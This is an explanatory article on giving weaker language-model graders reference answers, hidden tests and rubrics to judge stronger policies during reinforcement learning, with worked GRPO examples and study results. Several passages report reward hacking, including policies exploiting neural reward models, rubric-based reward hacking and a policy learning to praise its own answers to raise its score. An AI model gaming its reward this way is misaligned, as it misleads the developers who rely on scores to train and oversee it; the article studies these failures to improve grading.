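# Reference answers, hidden tests and rubrics that let weaker graders judge stronger policies

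## What the grader is shown and the policy is not

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at tasks such as solving mathematics problems, writing programs or answering medical questions. The model being trained is called the policy. The grader gives each response a score, called the reward. A grader can be a short program, but for many tasks it is a second language model, which papers also call a judge or a verifier.

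Such training depends on the grader telling good responses from bad ones, but a policy can become better at a task than the model that grades it. One remedy is to prepare material for each task in advance, such as a correct answer, and include it in the grader's prompt but not the policy's. A weaker grader that is given the answer may be able to grade work it could not have produced. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

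### The training loop

For each prompt in a training step, the policy writes several responses, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The grader scores every response. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scored responses more likely and lower-scored ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training the first of them for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That comes to about 5.3 million graded responses, far more than people could mark by hand.

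DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its own earlier work that many of the later experiments also use. GRPO rewards a response relative to the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group, and A_i is the advantage of response i. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the same advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. A clumsy or mistaken step in a response that ends well is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

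Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If only one response earns a 1, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division.

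If every response to a hard problem is wrong and the grader mistakenly rewards one, that response gets that same advantage of 3.87, more than twice what each correct response received in the easier group. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude from the theory that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes.

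### Why a weaker grader is a problem

A weak grader is worse at judging the task unaided, and is often less capable than the policy too. Developers use weak graders partly because millions of verdicts from a large model are expensive. A developer training the most capable model available also has no stronger model to do the grading.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well graders judge solutions as the models they grade improve. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Most graders accepted most of the correct solutions but had more trouble with wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large open model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much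 more capable Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so a difference in questions does not explain the drop.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models contradict themselves or make surface errors. A stronger model that misses a case early tends to carry the omission through consistently, and the finished solution reads well. These measurements involved no training. In training, the policy would also learn to write more of the wrong solutions that the grader accepts.

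A grading model often solves the problem itself and compares the response with its own solution. On hard problems that solution is frequently wrong. In the same study, Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where a grader rejected a correct response. If the grader will compare the response with a solution anyway, it makes sense to supply a better one.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used an early form of this method, which they called reference-guided grading, to evaluate chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave GPT-4, then a leading model, pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. When the prompt told it to work out the answer before judging, the failures fell to 6. They fell to 3 when GPT-4 first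 solved the problem in a separate conversation and the researchers put that solution in the grading prompt as a reference. GPT-4 could produce everything in the reference by itself. The reference helped because the candidate answers had been misleading GPT-4, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. Twenty judgments by a 2023 model are a small sample, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

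### Three forms of prepared material

Researchers use the term "privileged information" for material that is available during training but hidden from the policy. Venkatraman and colleagues include correct answers, rubrics and reference fixes for faulty code among their examples, but they give this material to an auxiliary model that predicts rewards, not to the grader. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give it to the grader. Their policy receives only a scientific question, while their grader also receives the policy's response, a list of criteria and the passage the question came from. They liken the grader to "an examiner with an answer key". Hiding the passage keeps the policy from learning to copy it, which would be useless later, when questions come without passages.

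A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the questions and criteria once. A smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, then graded 2,048 responses at every training step.

Privileged information takes three main forms, and they leave the grader with different amounts of work.

**A reference answer.** Suppose the policy is asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it independently with probability 1/5. The grader is given both the question and the answer, 448/15625, so it only has to find the final answer in the response and compare it with the reference. It doesn't need to know any probability theory. *DeepSeek-R1* required the policy to put its final answer in a marked box so that a simple program could find and check it. For free-form answers, the grader is more often a language model, and the reference may be a whole model response instead of a single number.

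**Hidden tests.** Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The grader has hidden unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program must give. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 5, 5, 4 should give 4. The grader only has to run the code, so any judgement about correctness has to be built into the tests. If the policy writes a program that sorts the list from high to low and returns the second entry, it passes the first test but fails the second, where it returns 5. Without the test on repeated numbers, this faulty program would have earned full reward.

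**A rubric.** When a question has no single answer to match and no code to test, as is true of many, experts or a capable model can write a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader, almost always a language model, judges the criteria one by one. In an invented example, someone writes that their father has had chest pain spreading to his left arm for half an hour and asks what to do.

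| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling emergency services at once | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about allergies and current medicines before suggesting aspirin | 3 | No | 0 |
| Advises the father to sit and rest | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −4 | No | 4 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, turn such verdicts into a reward as follows:

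reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for negative criteria avoided) / (sum of the absolute weights)

For the response in the table, this gives (5 + 2 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14, or 0.79. A blank response would still score 4/14, or 0.29, because it avoids the bad advice. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, every weight happened to be positive, so no response earned points for avoidance.

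Bhattarai and colleagues instead give part of a criterion's weight to an answer that partly satisfies it. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations and rubrics from OpenAI, uses weights between −10 and 10 and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a response gains nothing for avoiding a pitfall and loses points for falling into it. The response in the table would score 7/10, or 0.70, and a blank one would score 0. Under GRPO, the choice between the HealthBench score and Mahmoud and colleagues' formula usually makes no difference. On any given prompt, the two scores differ only by a fixed shift and rescaling, which GRPO removes by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The exception is a response whose penalties outweigh its points. HealthBench raises its score to zero, so the policy can't learn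 which of several such responses is the worst.

### False credit and false rejection

A grader with prepared material can still make two kinds of error. False credit, which the technical literature calls a false positive, is rewarding a response or criterion that does not deserve it. False rejection, or a false negative, is withholding a reward that a response or criterion does deserve. Gupta and Joshi define the rate of false credit as the probability of a reward when the response should have earned none, and the rate of false rejection as the probability of no reward when it should have earned one. They add that what a response "should" earn depends on what the designer wants. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning deserves its reward if the designer cares only about final answers, but rewarding it is false credit if the designer wants sound reasoning.

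*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a false rejection on the islands question. A model answered 0.028672, which equals 448/15625 exactly, but a checker rejected the answer because it was not written as a fraction. The paper also gives an example of false credit, in which a language model grader passed a response that had miscopied the problem and left its answer box empty. Over 500 mathematics problems, the rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and gave no false credit, while the language model made 81 false rejections and gave false credit 168 times.

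Grading with a rubric produces smaller but more numerous errors, because the grader can misjudge each criterion. If the grader in the chest-pain example wrongly accepted the criterion about allergies and medicines, the reward would rise from 0.79 to 1. Mahmoud and colleagues checked several graders against the majority verdict of three frontier models on the same medical responses and rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B gave false credit in 4.8% of its verdicts and false rejection in 3.2%. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini had rates of 10.3% and 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a false rejection rate of only 1.0% but gave false credit in 37.1% of its verdicts. The three frontier models are a stronger standard, but they can also be mistaken. Still, graders using identical rubrics differed widely, so accuracy depends a good deal on the grader's ability.

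Even matching against a reference answer involves a trade-off. *TinyV* (2025) found that most false rejections by rule-based checkers occur because the rules cannot parse ordinary words in the response or the reference. Language models handle wording better. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger, and that language models are more accurate on a fixed set of responses. But the language models were also more open to reward hacking, in which the training reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

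## Three views of what preparation can achieve

A grader with a correct reference can still misjudge a response, and researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some think that material prepared beforehand can largely replace ability in the grader, so that a small model or even a short program can train a much better policy. Others think that preparation shifts the difficulty to whoever writes the material and to the grader that has to apply it. Still others think that material written before training stops working as the policy improves, so someone has to keep renewing it. Several papers argue for two of these positions.

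### Preparation in place of ability

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku is slow to solve, but a finished grid is quick to check. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

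Wei argues that a developer can make checking easier by "front-loading some research about the task". An answer key makes it trivial to check a final answer in a mathematics competition, however hard the problem was. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but good test cases let a grader check any program quickly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous Dutch players would help, but Wei concedes that checking would still take work in many cases, presumably because a response can name a player who isn't on the list.

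He then gives five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

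An answer key or a set of tests mostly makes grading faster, easier to scale and less noisy. A rubric can also rank responses, because they earn different numbers of points. None of these creates agreement where people disagree about what a good answer is. Wei supports his argument by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few tasks that are hard to check, which weakens it as evidence for his argument.

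*DeepSeek-R1* gives practical reasons for preferring prepared answers and tests. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used fixed rules and test cases instead of neural reward models, which are networks trained to score responses. Its researchers had observed that policies learn to exploit such networks during large-scale training, and retraining the networks would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

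DeepSeek trained a policy using rules that cannot solve mathematics problems themselves, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect the method to work for "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however complex people find it. They exclude tasks such as writing, for which they could not construct reliable rules. In the last stage of training they used neural reward models for general requests, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

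A language model that compares responses with a reference is also a neural network, so DeepSeek's objection may apply to it too. DeepSeek's experience is clearer evidence for using prepared answers than for using weak language models as graders.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) extends the argument to language models. The paper presents a system that rewrites advanced mathematics problems in equivalent forms to test whether models can still solve them. The tested models see only the problem, while every model that helps write or grade the test also has the reference answer, a full solution or both. The paper argues that the system "does not require frontier-level reasoning from any of its components" because checking a proof against a known answer is easier than writing a proof. It adds that voting among several graders works well here because each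 is already fairly reliable.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone would trust a student who can't answer an exam question to grade it without an answer key. They recommend giving the grader a reference answer written by a person. In their tests, a weak grader with good references agreed more with human annotators than a stronger grader with model-written references did.

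### What a reference gives a limited grader

The answer to the earlier question about seven islands, 448/15625, follows from the laws of probability. The reference contains nothing that the question doesn't already imply. It helps only because the grader may be unable to do the calculation or may get it wrong.

A researcher's blog post, *Rethinking Verifiability*, works out a version of this argument. Let x be the question, y the response, v the correct verdict and z some further material. If x and y fully determine v, then z cannot add any information about it:

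I(v; z | x, y) = 0

The left side is the information that z gives about v to someone who already knows x and y. A grader with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from z, but a real grader might, because z can contain results that would take a lot of computation to work out.

The post distinguishes two kinds of helpful material. Auxiliary information is something a system can generate from the question and response, such as a critique or a record of what the code did when run. Privileged information is something we don't know how to generate from them. The true answer to a competition problem is privileged because no program can check a solution without it. In both cases, the post assumes that the question and response determine whether the response is correct.

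For many requests that assumption is false. Whether a man is a Dutch footballer depends on facts about the world, and whether a summary is short enough depends on what the reader wanted. In such cases I(v; z | x, y) can be greater than zero, and the reference adds information that the grader could not reach by thinking longer. A large model may have learned the facts about the footballer in training, but it has not learned what one particular reader wants.

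What a developer can substitute for a reference depends on what the reference provides. If it only saves computation, a stronger grader or more time to think could replace it. If it supplies a missing fact or preference, even the strongest grader needs it. But only someone who knows the fact or holds the preference can write such a reference, and getting one is often harder than looking up the answer to a competition problem.

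### Preparation moves the difficulty

Good questions and reference answers take a lot of work to write. Krumdick and colleagues had experts in business and finance write 160 questions with reference answers, and each question took about an hour. Training the first DeepSeek policy took 1.6 passes through its data. Given the number of training steps, that implies about 208,000 different questions. At an hour each, writing them would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work.

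Developers can look for problems that already have answers, or have a model write the material, as Bhattarai and colleagues did. But a model's references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues show one that GPT-4 wrote for a question about the area of a triangle. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, gave the area as 0 instead of 3, and wrongly stated that the three corners lie on a straight line. A grader that relied on this reference would reject every correct response and reward any response that made the same mistake.

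Applying the material can also take expertise. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finance criterion that requires the response to state that "shocking basis causes nonlinear effects in margin calls". The basis is the difference between an asset's price and the price of a futures contract on it. A grader that knows no finance could find that exact wording in a response, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a differently worded passage makes the same claim or only discusses the same topic.

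Mahmoud and colleagues separate errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They detect the errors by checking graders against three frontier models that use the same rubrics. To detect the faults, they compare strong graders that use the rubric with strong graders that judge overall quality without it. If the graders with the rubric prefer a response that the others consider worse, the rubric has probably left out something important. They conclude that better grading "does not by itself ensure that rubric gains correspond to broader quality gains".

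Tests leave things out too, as the example of the second-largest number showed. Because a test suite "covers only a fraction of the input domain", *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses formal verification, which proves that a program is correct for every input. But this requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and the proof covers only what the specification states. Verification usually also needs annotations to help the proof, such as facts that remain true each time the program repeats a loop. According to the paper, supplying these is the bottleneck in practice.

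For some tasks, the written request doesn't contain everything the grader must check. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating graders with a coding agent, gives the example of an agent handling a refund. The agent has to ask for confirmation before making the refund and report back afterwards, but these duties come from the business's policy, not the task. A grader written from the task alone would pass an agent that ignored them. *Veritas* also notes that a coding agent normally checks its work by running tests, but "a verifier has no tests to run".

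A single reference answer covers least when many different responses would be acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why with a procedure that generates random strings and checks each with a perfect grader until the grader accepts one. The larger the share of acceptable strings, the sooner the procedure finds one, so answering gets easier. The grader still has to tell borderline responses apart, so grading such tasks can be harder than answering them. If there is only one correct answer, the grader just has to compare the response with it.

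The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), argues that good grading has to meet three demands and that most existing methods meet only two:

| Method | Cheap enough for training | Reflects what the user wants | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a small part | Relatively |
| Language model graders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

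The comparison treats language model graders as one group, whether or not they have a reference. People who think preparation can replace ability would say that having a reference is decisive, since a good one leaves the grader with fewer judgements for a policy to exploit. The Qwen Team would reply that tests, rubrics and other prepared checks only approximate what someone wants. People often can't state all their expectations until a bad result shows them what they left out.

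### Material that goes out of date

If gaps in the grading material show up only through bad results, nobody can finish that material before training starts. *The Verification Horizon* draws this conclusion, claiming that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow".

One is that the policy learns everything it can from the material. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how, as a policy improves, more of its responses meet all the criteria, and the rubric stops distinguishing good responses from better ones. Under GRPO, a rubric has no effect once every response to a prompt earns full marks, even if it is still accurate.

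The other argument is that training produces behaviour that the rubric's writers never considered. Rezaei and colleagues say that criteria written in advance "cannot realistically cover every unexpected (and desired) pattern". Their example is a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion worth nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a correct but unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both earn full marks, so training on these scores does not favour the useful addition.

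They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the true quality of a response is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. Training on the rubric will then change the policy somewhat differently from how training on true quality would. They prove an upper limit on the difference:

difference between the updates ≤ G × W

Here G measures how sensitive the policy's response probabilities are to its parameters, and W is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria that matter lowers W and so tightens the limit. The actual difference can be much smaller than the limit, so the result doesn't prove that a fixed rubric must fail.

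The result is more useful when combined with the fact that GRPO compares responses with one another, so a missing criterion does no harm as long as every response does equally well on it. Rezaei and colleagues mention that other researchers saw the policy start to praise its own answers during rubric-based training, for instance by calling its advice the most relevant. If no response does this at the start, the rubric doesn't need a rule against it. The omission matters once some responses do it and the grader scores them higher for it. An unchanged rubric can therefore be good enough for the first policy and too weak for a later one.

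*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a more sweeping result. For any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible measure of true quality that has no correlation with scores on those criteria. The survey calls this a "theoretical ceiling". But the theorem shows only that such a measure exists, not that the quality doctors or chemists care about is like that, so the case for renewal rests more on what happens in training.

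*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) combines privileged information with criteria that are renewed during training. Its policy searches for sources and writes long research reports, for which Shao and colleagues consider "a small set of fixed criteria inadequate". A language model keeps writing new criteria as training proceeds. It can see documents from several searches and several responses to the same question, none of which the policy has when it begins to write. Shao and colleagues say this information makes checking easier than answering. They therefore agree with Wei about the value of information, but want to keep gathering it.

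The argument for renewal is weakest where a question has one definite answer. 448/15625 remains correct however good the policy becomes. The policy will stop learning from the question once it always gets it right, but harder questions would solve that without changing the old key. Renewal also makes versions of the policy hard to compare. The survey on rubrics warns that when the criteria keep changing, a higher score may reflect a different standard instead of a better policy.

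### A simple model of the disagreement

A small model can show what each position depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements.

The grader must decide whether a response is correct. Without a key, it first tries to solve the problem, and it succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, it compares the response with its own answer and reaches the right verdict 97% of the time. If it fails, its verdict is right 55% of the time, a little better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is:

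accuracy without a key = 0.97s + 0.55(1 − s)

A grader with a key skips the solving and compares the response with the key, which is correct with probability k. It is right 97% of the time when the key is correct and 10% of the time when the key is wrong:

accuracy with a key = 0.97k + 0.10(1 − k)

| Grader | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, no key (s = 0.3) | 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.7 | 68% |
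| Strong, no key (s = 0.8) | 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 | 89% |
| Weak, with a key (k = 0.95) | 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 | 93% |

The key raises the weak grader's accuracy by 25 points, above that of the strong grader. The formula for a grader with a key does not contain s, which is the strongest form of the claim that preparation replaces ability.

The weak grader's lead over the strong grader is small, though. It disappears if either the key is correct less than about 90% of the time, instead of 95%, or the weak grader compares responses with a correct key accurately less than about 93% of the time, instead of 97%. If some tasks have no key and the weak grader has to judge them unaided, it needs keys for at least 84% of tasks to stay ahead. Modest problems with two of these factors at once would be enough to reverse the result.

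The improvement over the same weak grader without a key is much less vulnerable to errors in the key. The weak grader would do better without the key only if the key were right less than about 66% of the time. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who has no stronger grader.

The assumption that the grader is right only 10% of the time when the key is wrong is pessimistic. It fits a policy that is usually right, because the grader would reject correct answers that don't match the key. A policy that makes many different mistakes would mostly give wrong answers that also differ from the key, and the grader would be right to reject them. If the figure were 50%, the weak grader would keep its lead as long as the key was right more than 82% of the time.

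Accuracy is also only a rough guide to how much errors harm training. If the key is wrong and the grader rejects every response to a question, the error wastes computing time without teaching the policy anything false, but if a few responses share the key's mistake, the policy learns it.

The views differ on the numbers in the model and whether those numbers stay the same. If preparation replaces ability, a weak grader should compare responses with a key nearly as well as a strong one does. The model assumes this by using 97% for both, but experiments can measure it. A strong grader might also notice that a key is wrong and overrule it, so ability would matter even with a key.

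Those who think preparation moves the difficulty doubt that k is close to 0.95 for real answer keys and tests. They also doubt that anyone can write adequate keys for most tasks, particularly open-ended ones, where the key is a list of criteria that must be complete to be correct.

The argument about training is that the 97% figure may fall as training goes on, because it describes a grader reading responses from a policy that has not yet learned to mislead it. The grading material may also cover less of what matters as the policy's behaviour changes, even if the grader applies it as well as before.

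The model also applies only if someone or something can produce a key that is usually right. For problems that no expert has solved, k has no obvious source, so a developer would need to obtain answers another way or do without them.

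## How much a reference answer helps a weak grader

To measure how much a reference answer helps, researchers take a fixed set of responses that people have already judged and compare a grader's accuracy on them with and without the reference in its prompt. No model is trained, so any change in accuracy must come from the change in the prompt.

### Grading questions the grader cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues had six models answer 200 questions, of which 160 were their own business and finance questions and 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an older chatbot benchmark. Three annotators with finance degrees marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped about 14% of the responses because the annotators reached no clear majority.

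Five of the models then graded the rest in two formats. In single grading, the grader received one response and labeled it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it received one correct and one incorrect response and chose the better one. It graded each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

The study measures agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

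κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the grader and the annotators agreed, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A grader that agrees 85% of the time where chance would give 50% has a kappa of 0.70.

The researchers also knew which questions each grader had answered correctly itself. Each cell in the table gives two kappa values for pairwise grading, the first for questions the grader had answered correctly and the second for questions it had answered wrongly.

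| Grader | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five graders did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly than on those they had answered correctly. The smallest grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, did badly on both in this format but showed the same pattern as the others in single grading. A benchmark average can hide this weakness if the grader can answer most of the questions. In training, the weakness would show on the hardest questions, where the policy has the most left to learn.

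The middle column is a useful baseline because a reference the grader writes itself contains nothing it couldn't have worked out alone. For all five graders, their own reference raised agreement on questions they could answer and lowered it on questions they couldn't, where the reference was wrong. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on the first kind and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on the second. Over all questions, its kappa was 0.47 with no reference, 0.64 with its own and 0.85 with a human one. A little under half of the total improvement therefore came from having a worked answer to compare with, and the rest came from having a better answer than GPT-4o could write.

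With human references, GPT-4o graded the questions it had got wrong almost as well as the others. This fits the assumption in the previous section's illustrative accuracy model, as do the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. But Phi-4 and Yi 1.5 34B were clearly worse at grading questions they couldn't answer, even with the reference answers.

The annotators also had the human references when they marked the responses, so a grader with the same reference was working to the same standard. If the reference left out an acceptable answer, the grader and the annotators would probably have made the same mistake. The questions have unambiguous answers, so this probably matters less here than for open-ended requests.

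### Correctness matters more than who wrote the reference

Krumdick and colleagues also tested cheaper and worse references. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so they could compare its answers with the human references.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
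| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so a developer may be able to have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them. An irrelevant reference did no harm, but a plausible but wrong one was much worse than no reference because it led the graders to reject many correct responses.

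Krumdick and colleagues found that programs measuring how similar a response is to the reference graded the pairs less well than language models given the same references. ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, reached a kappa of 0.26, and the best text-embedding model, which compares passages by meaning, reached 0.38. Yi 1.5 34B, the worst of the language models, reached 0.50. A long worked answer can share most of its wording with the reference and still be wrong in one figure, so a grader needs some ability to compare the two.

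### How far weak graders catch up

Krumdick and colleagues claim that good references can lift a weak grader above a stronger one. This holds in single grading, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own references had 0.52. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. This may be partly because a weak grader's choice depends more on which response comes first, and the pairwise test counts a choice that changes with the order as a tie. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references did better in both formats than GPT-4o with no reference.

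This comparison gives the reference only to the weak grader. A developer with references could also give them to the strong grader, and would then want to know how much accuracy they would lose by using the cheaper model. Two other studies let us check both comparisons on other tasks.

*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) tested two Google models as graders, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first test used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the grader has to pick the one people preferred. The privileged information was a short set of guidelines for each type of prompt, such as a preference for concrete examples over general description, rather than an answer to each prompt. With the guidelines, Flash's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, about level with an unaided Pro at 88.1%. Pro's rose to 94.4%, which would have placed it third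 on the benchmark's public ranking in February 2025, among models trained specially for the task.

Gemini Pro wrote the guidelines for the benchmark's chat and safety prompts after reading 20 rated responses from each subset, and the graders then applied them to every prompt in that subset. These guidelines partly describe what the human raters happened to like, so they would probably help less with a new kind of request. The researchers wrote the guideline for the harder chat and reasoning prompts by hand.

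Their second test, Vibe-Eval, is closer to grading with an answer key. It has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by a person. About five people compared two models' responses to each question on a scale from −3 to 3. The study measures the Spearman correlation between each grader's ranking and these people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

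| Material in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Guidelines | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Image description | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reference answer | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A single human rater reached 0.55. Pro did slightly better than that with the reference answer alone, while Flash also needed the guidelines. The comparison favours the models, because each model graded every pair eight times, which evens out random variation, while the human figure is for one person's rating. The human raters also had the reference answers. The paper gives two accounts of where the guidelines came from. In one, the researchers wrote them to favour correctness over length. In the other, a model derived them from the human ratings that the graders were later compared with, which would inflate the scores.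 The row for the reference answer alone avoids that problem and shows most of the improvement.

Without a reference, the larger model was no better than the smaller one. It scored higher only when both had the answer, so its advantage here was in using the reference.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested the widest range of graders, 11 open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models judged 1,385 pairs of responses to requests such as summarising a document or rewriting a text. GPT-4o, which was stronger than all 11, wrote the references. The smaller graders gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. With references, Gemma 2 9B reached 85.7%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B without them. However, Qwen 2.5 14B did about a point worse with references.

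The next table shows the three studies together. In each pair, the first number is without the prepared material and the second is with it.

| Test and material | Weaker grader | Stronger grader | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues, single responses, human references | Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.25 → 0.63 | GPT-4o: 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, pairs, human references | Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.17 → 0.56 | GPT-4o: 0.47 → 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
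| RewardBench, guidelines | Gemini Flash: 82.1% → 88.0% | Gemini Pro: 88.1% → 94.4% | 6.0 → 6.4 points |
| Vibe-Eval, reference answers | Gemini Flash: 0.28 → 0.49 | Gemini Pro: 0.28 → 0.57 | 0 → 0.08 |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o references | Models up to 9B: 70.5% → 77.1% | 70B and 72B models: 82.3% → 84.0% | 11.8 → 6.9 points |

In four of the five rows, the weaker grader with the material did at least about as well as the stronger grader without it. When both had the material, the gap between them narrowed in only two rows. So a reference can make up for a large difference in ability when the stronger grader has none, but the stronger grader will often use the same reference better.

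These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what a grader can do today. The comparisons between weak and strong graders are more likely to still hold, although a small current model may compare answers well enough that the gap matters less.

Even a grader with no mathematical ability can do well on hard mathematics problems if it has the answers. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues collected 136 expert comparisons of solutions to olympiad-level problems and gave the graders complete human-written solutions. The best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a correlation of 0.71 with the experts, up from 0.34 without the solutions. A simple program that only checked final answers reached 0.60, much better than Claude without the solutions. The program can't distinguish a nearly complete solution from a hopeless one, which probably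 explains some of the gap between it and Claude with the solutions.

### The grader needs instructions too

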